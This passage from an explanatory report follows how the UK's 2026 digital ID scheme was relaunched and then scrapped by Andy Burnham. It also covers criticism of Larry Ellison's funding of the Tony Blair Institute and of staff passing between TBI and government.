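The government then tried to relaunch the scheme as a convenience. On 10 March it opened a public consultation, and the minister promised to show a prototype the same day, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital ID* (2026). In June Wain wrote in the New Statesman about what Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, must do to save Labour. On 18 July Burnham, by then Labour leader and about to become prime minister, announced through a spokesperson that he would scrap digital ID. A cross-party committee of MPs had already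 called the scheme a "fiasco", according to Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026).

AFP's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) reported Burnham's spokesperson as saying the money and time would go to priorities such as the cost of living. Dunlop and Rutter replied that the government had never funded the scheme in its spending review, so there were no savings to redeploy. They blamed its failure on a secretive and rushed process in Downing Street, with no budget and little effort to prepare the public. Big Brother Watch's *ITV* (2026) instead credited campaigns like its own. Both probably mattered. Burnham also had his own reasons for doubt, having been responsible for identity cards as a junior minister in the 2000s. Days after Starmer's announcement, he had warned that the new scheme could take up a huge amount of time and come to nothing.

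Right-to-work checks remain mandatory. Dunlop and Rutter expected the government to continue with One Login, its single account for public services, and a digital wallet for official documents. Puddick and Wain had wanted to build digital ID on One Login, so part of the groundwork survives. The NAO's September 2026 report treats the national scheme as cancelled, and there has been no sign of a revival since.

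### Larry Ellison's money

Critics say TBI's enthusiasm for technology reflects the interests of Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, an American database and cloud computing company whose customers include governments. In *The anxious ghost of Tony Blair strikes again* (2026), Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, put Ellison's funding of TBI at £130 million and accused the institute of brokering contracts for technology companies. Varoufakis is a hostile critic who also calls Blair a war criminal, so his figure is better treated as an allegation than an audited total. TBI does not seem to have answered him.

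A more specific concern is access to government. Shone (2026), in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, reported that TBI and the Ellison Institute of Technology had both placed senior staff in the department that develops AI policy. In one case, TBI hired the civil servant in charge of the government's AI programme, then lent them back to the department to do their old job. Shone described this as a potential loophole in the rules on former officials using their connections.

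Blair has supported identity schemes for decades, as Biometric Update's *All sides in UK digital ID debate firmly entrenched* noted, and he tried to introduce one as prime minister, so the idea of digital ID, at least, can't have come from Ellison's money. A large donation can still matter without changing anyone's mind, because it pays for more staff, papers and contact with ministers on the subjects the donor cares about. Critics have focused on Blair and TBI, and no evidence has emerged that Ellison influenced anything Wain wrote.
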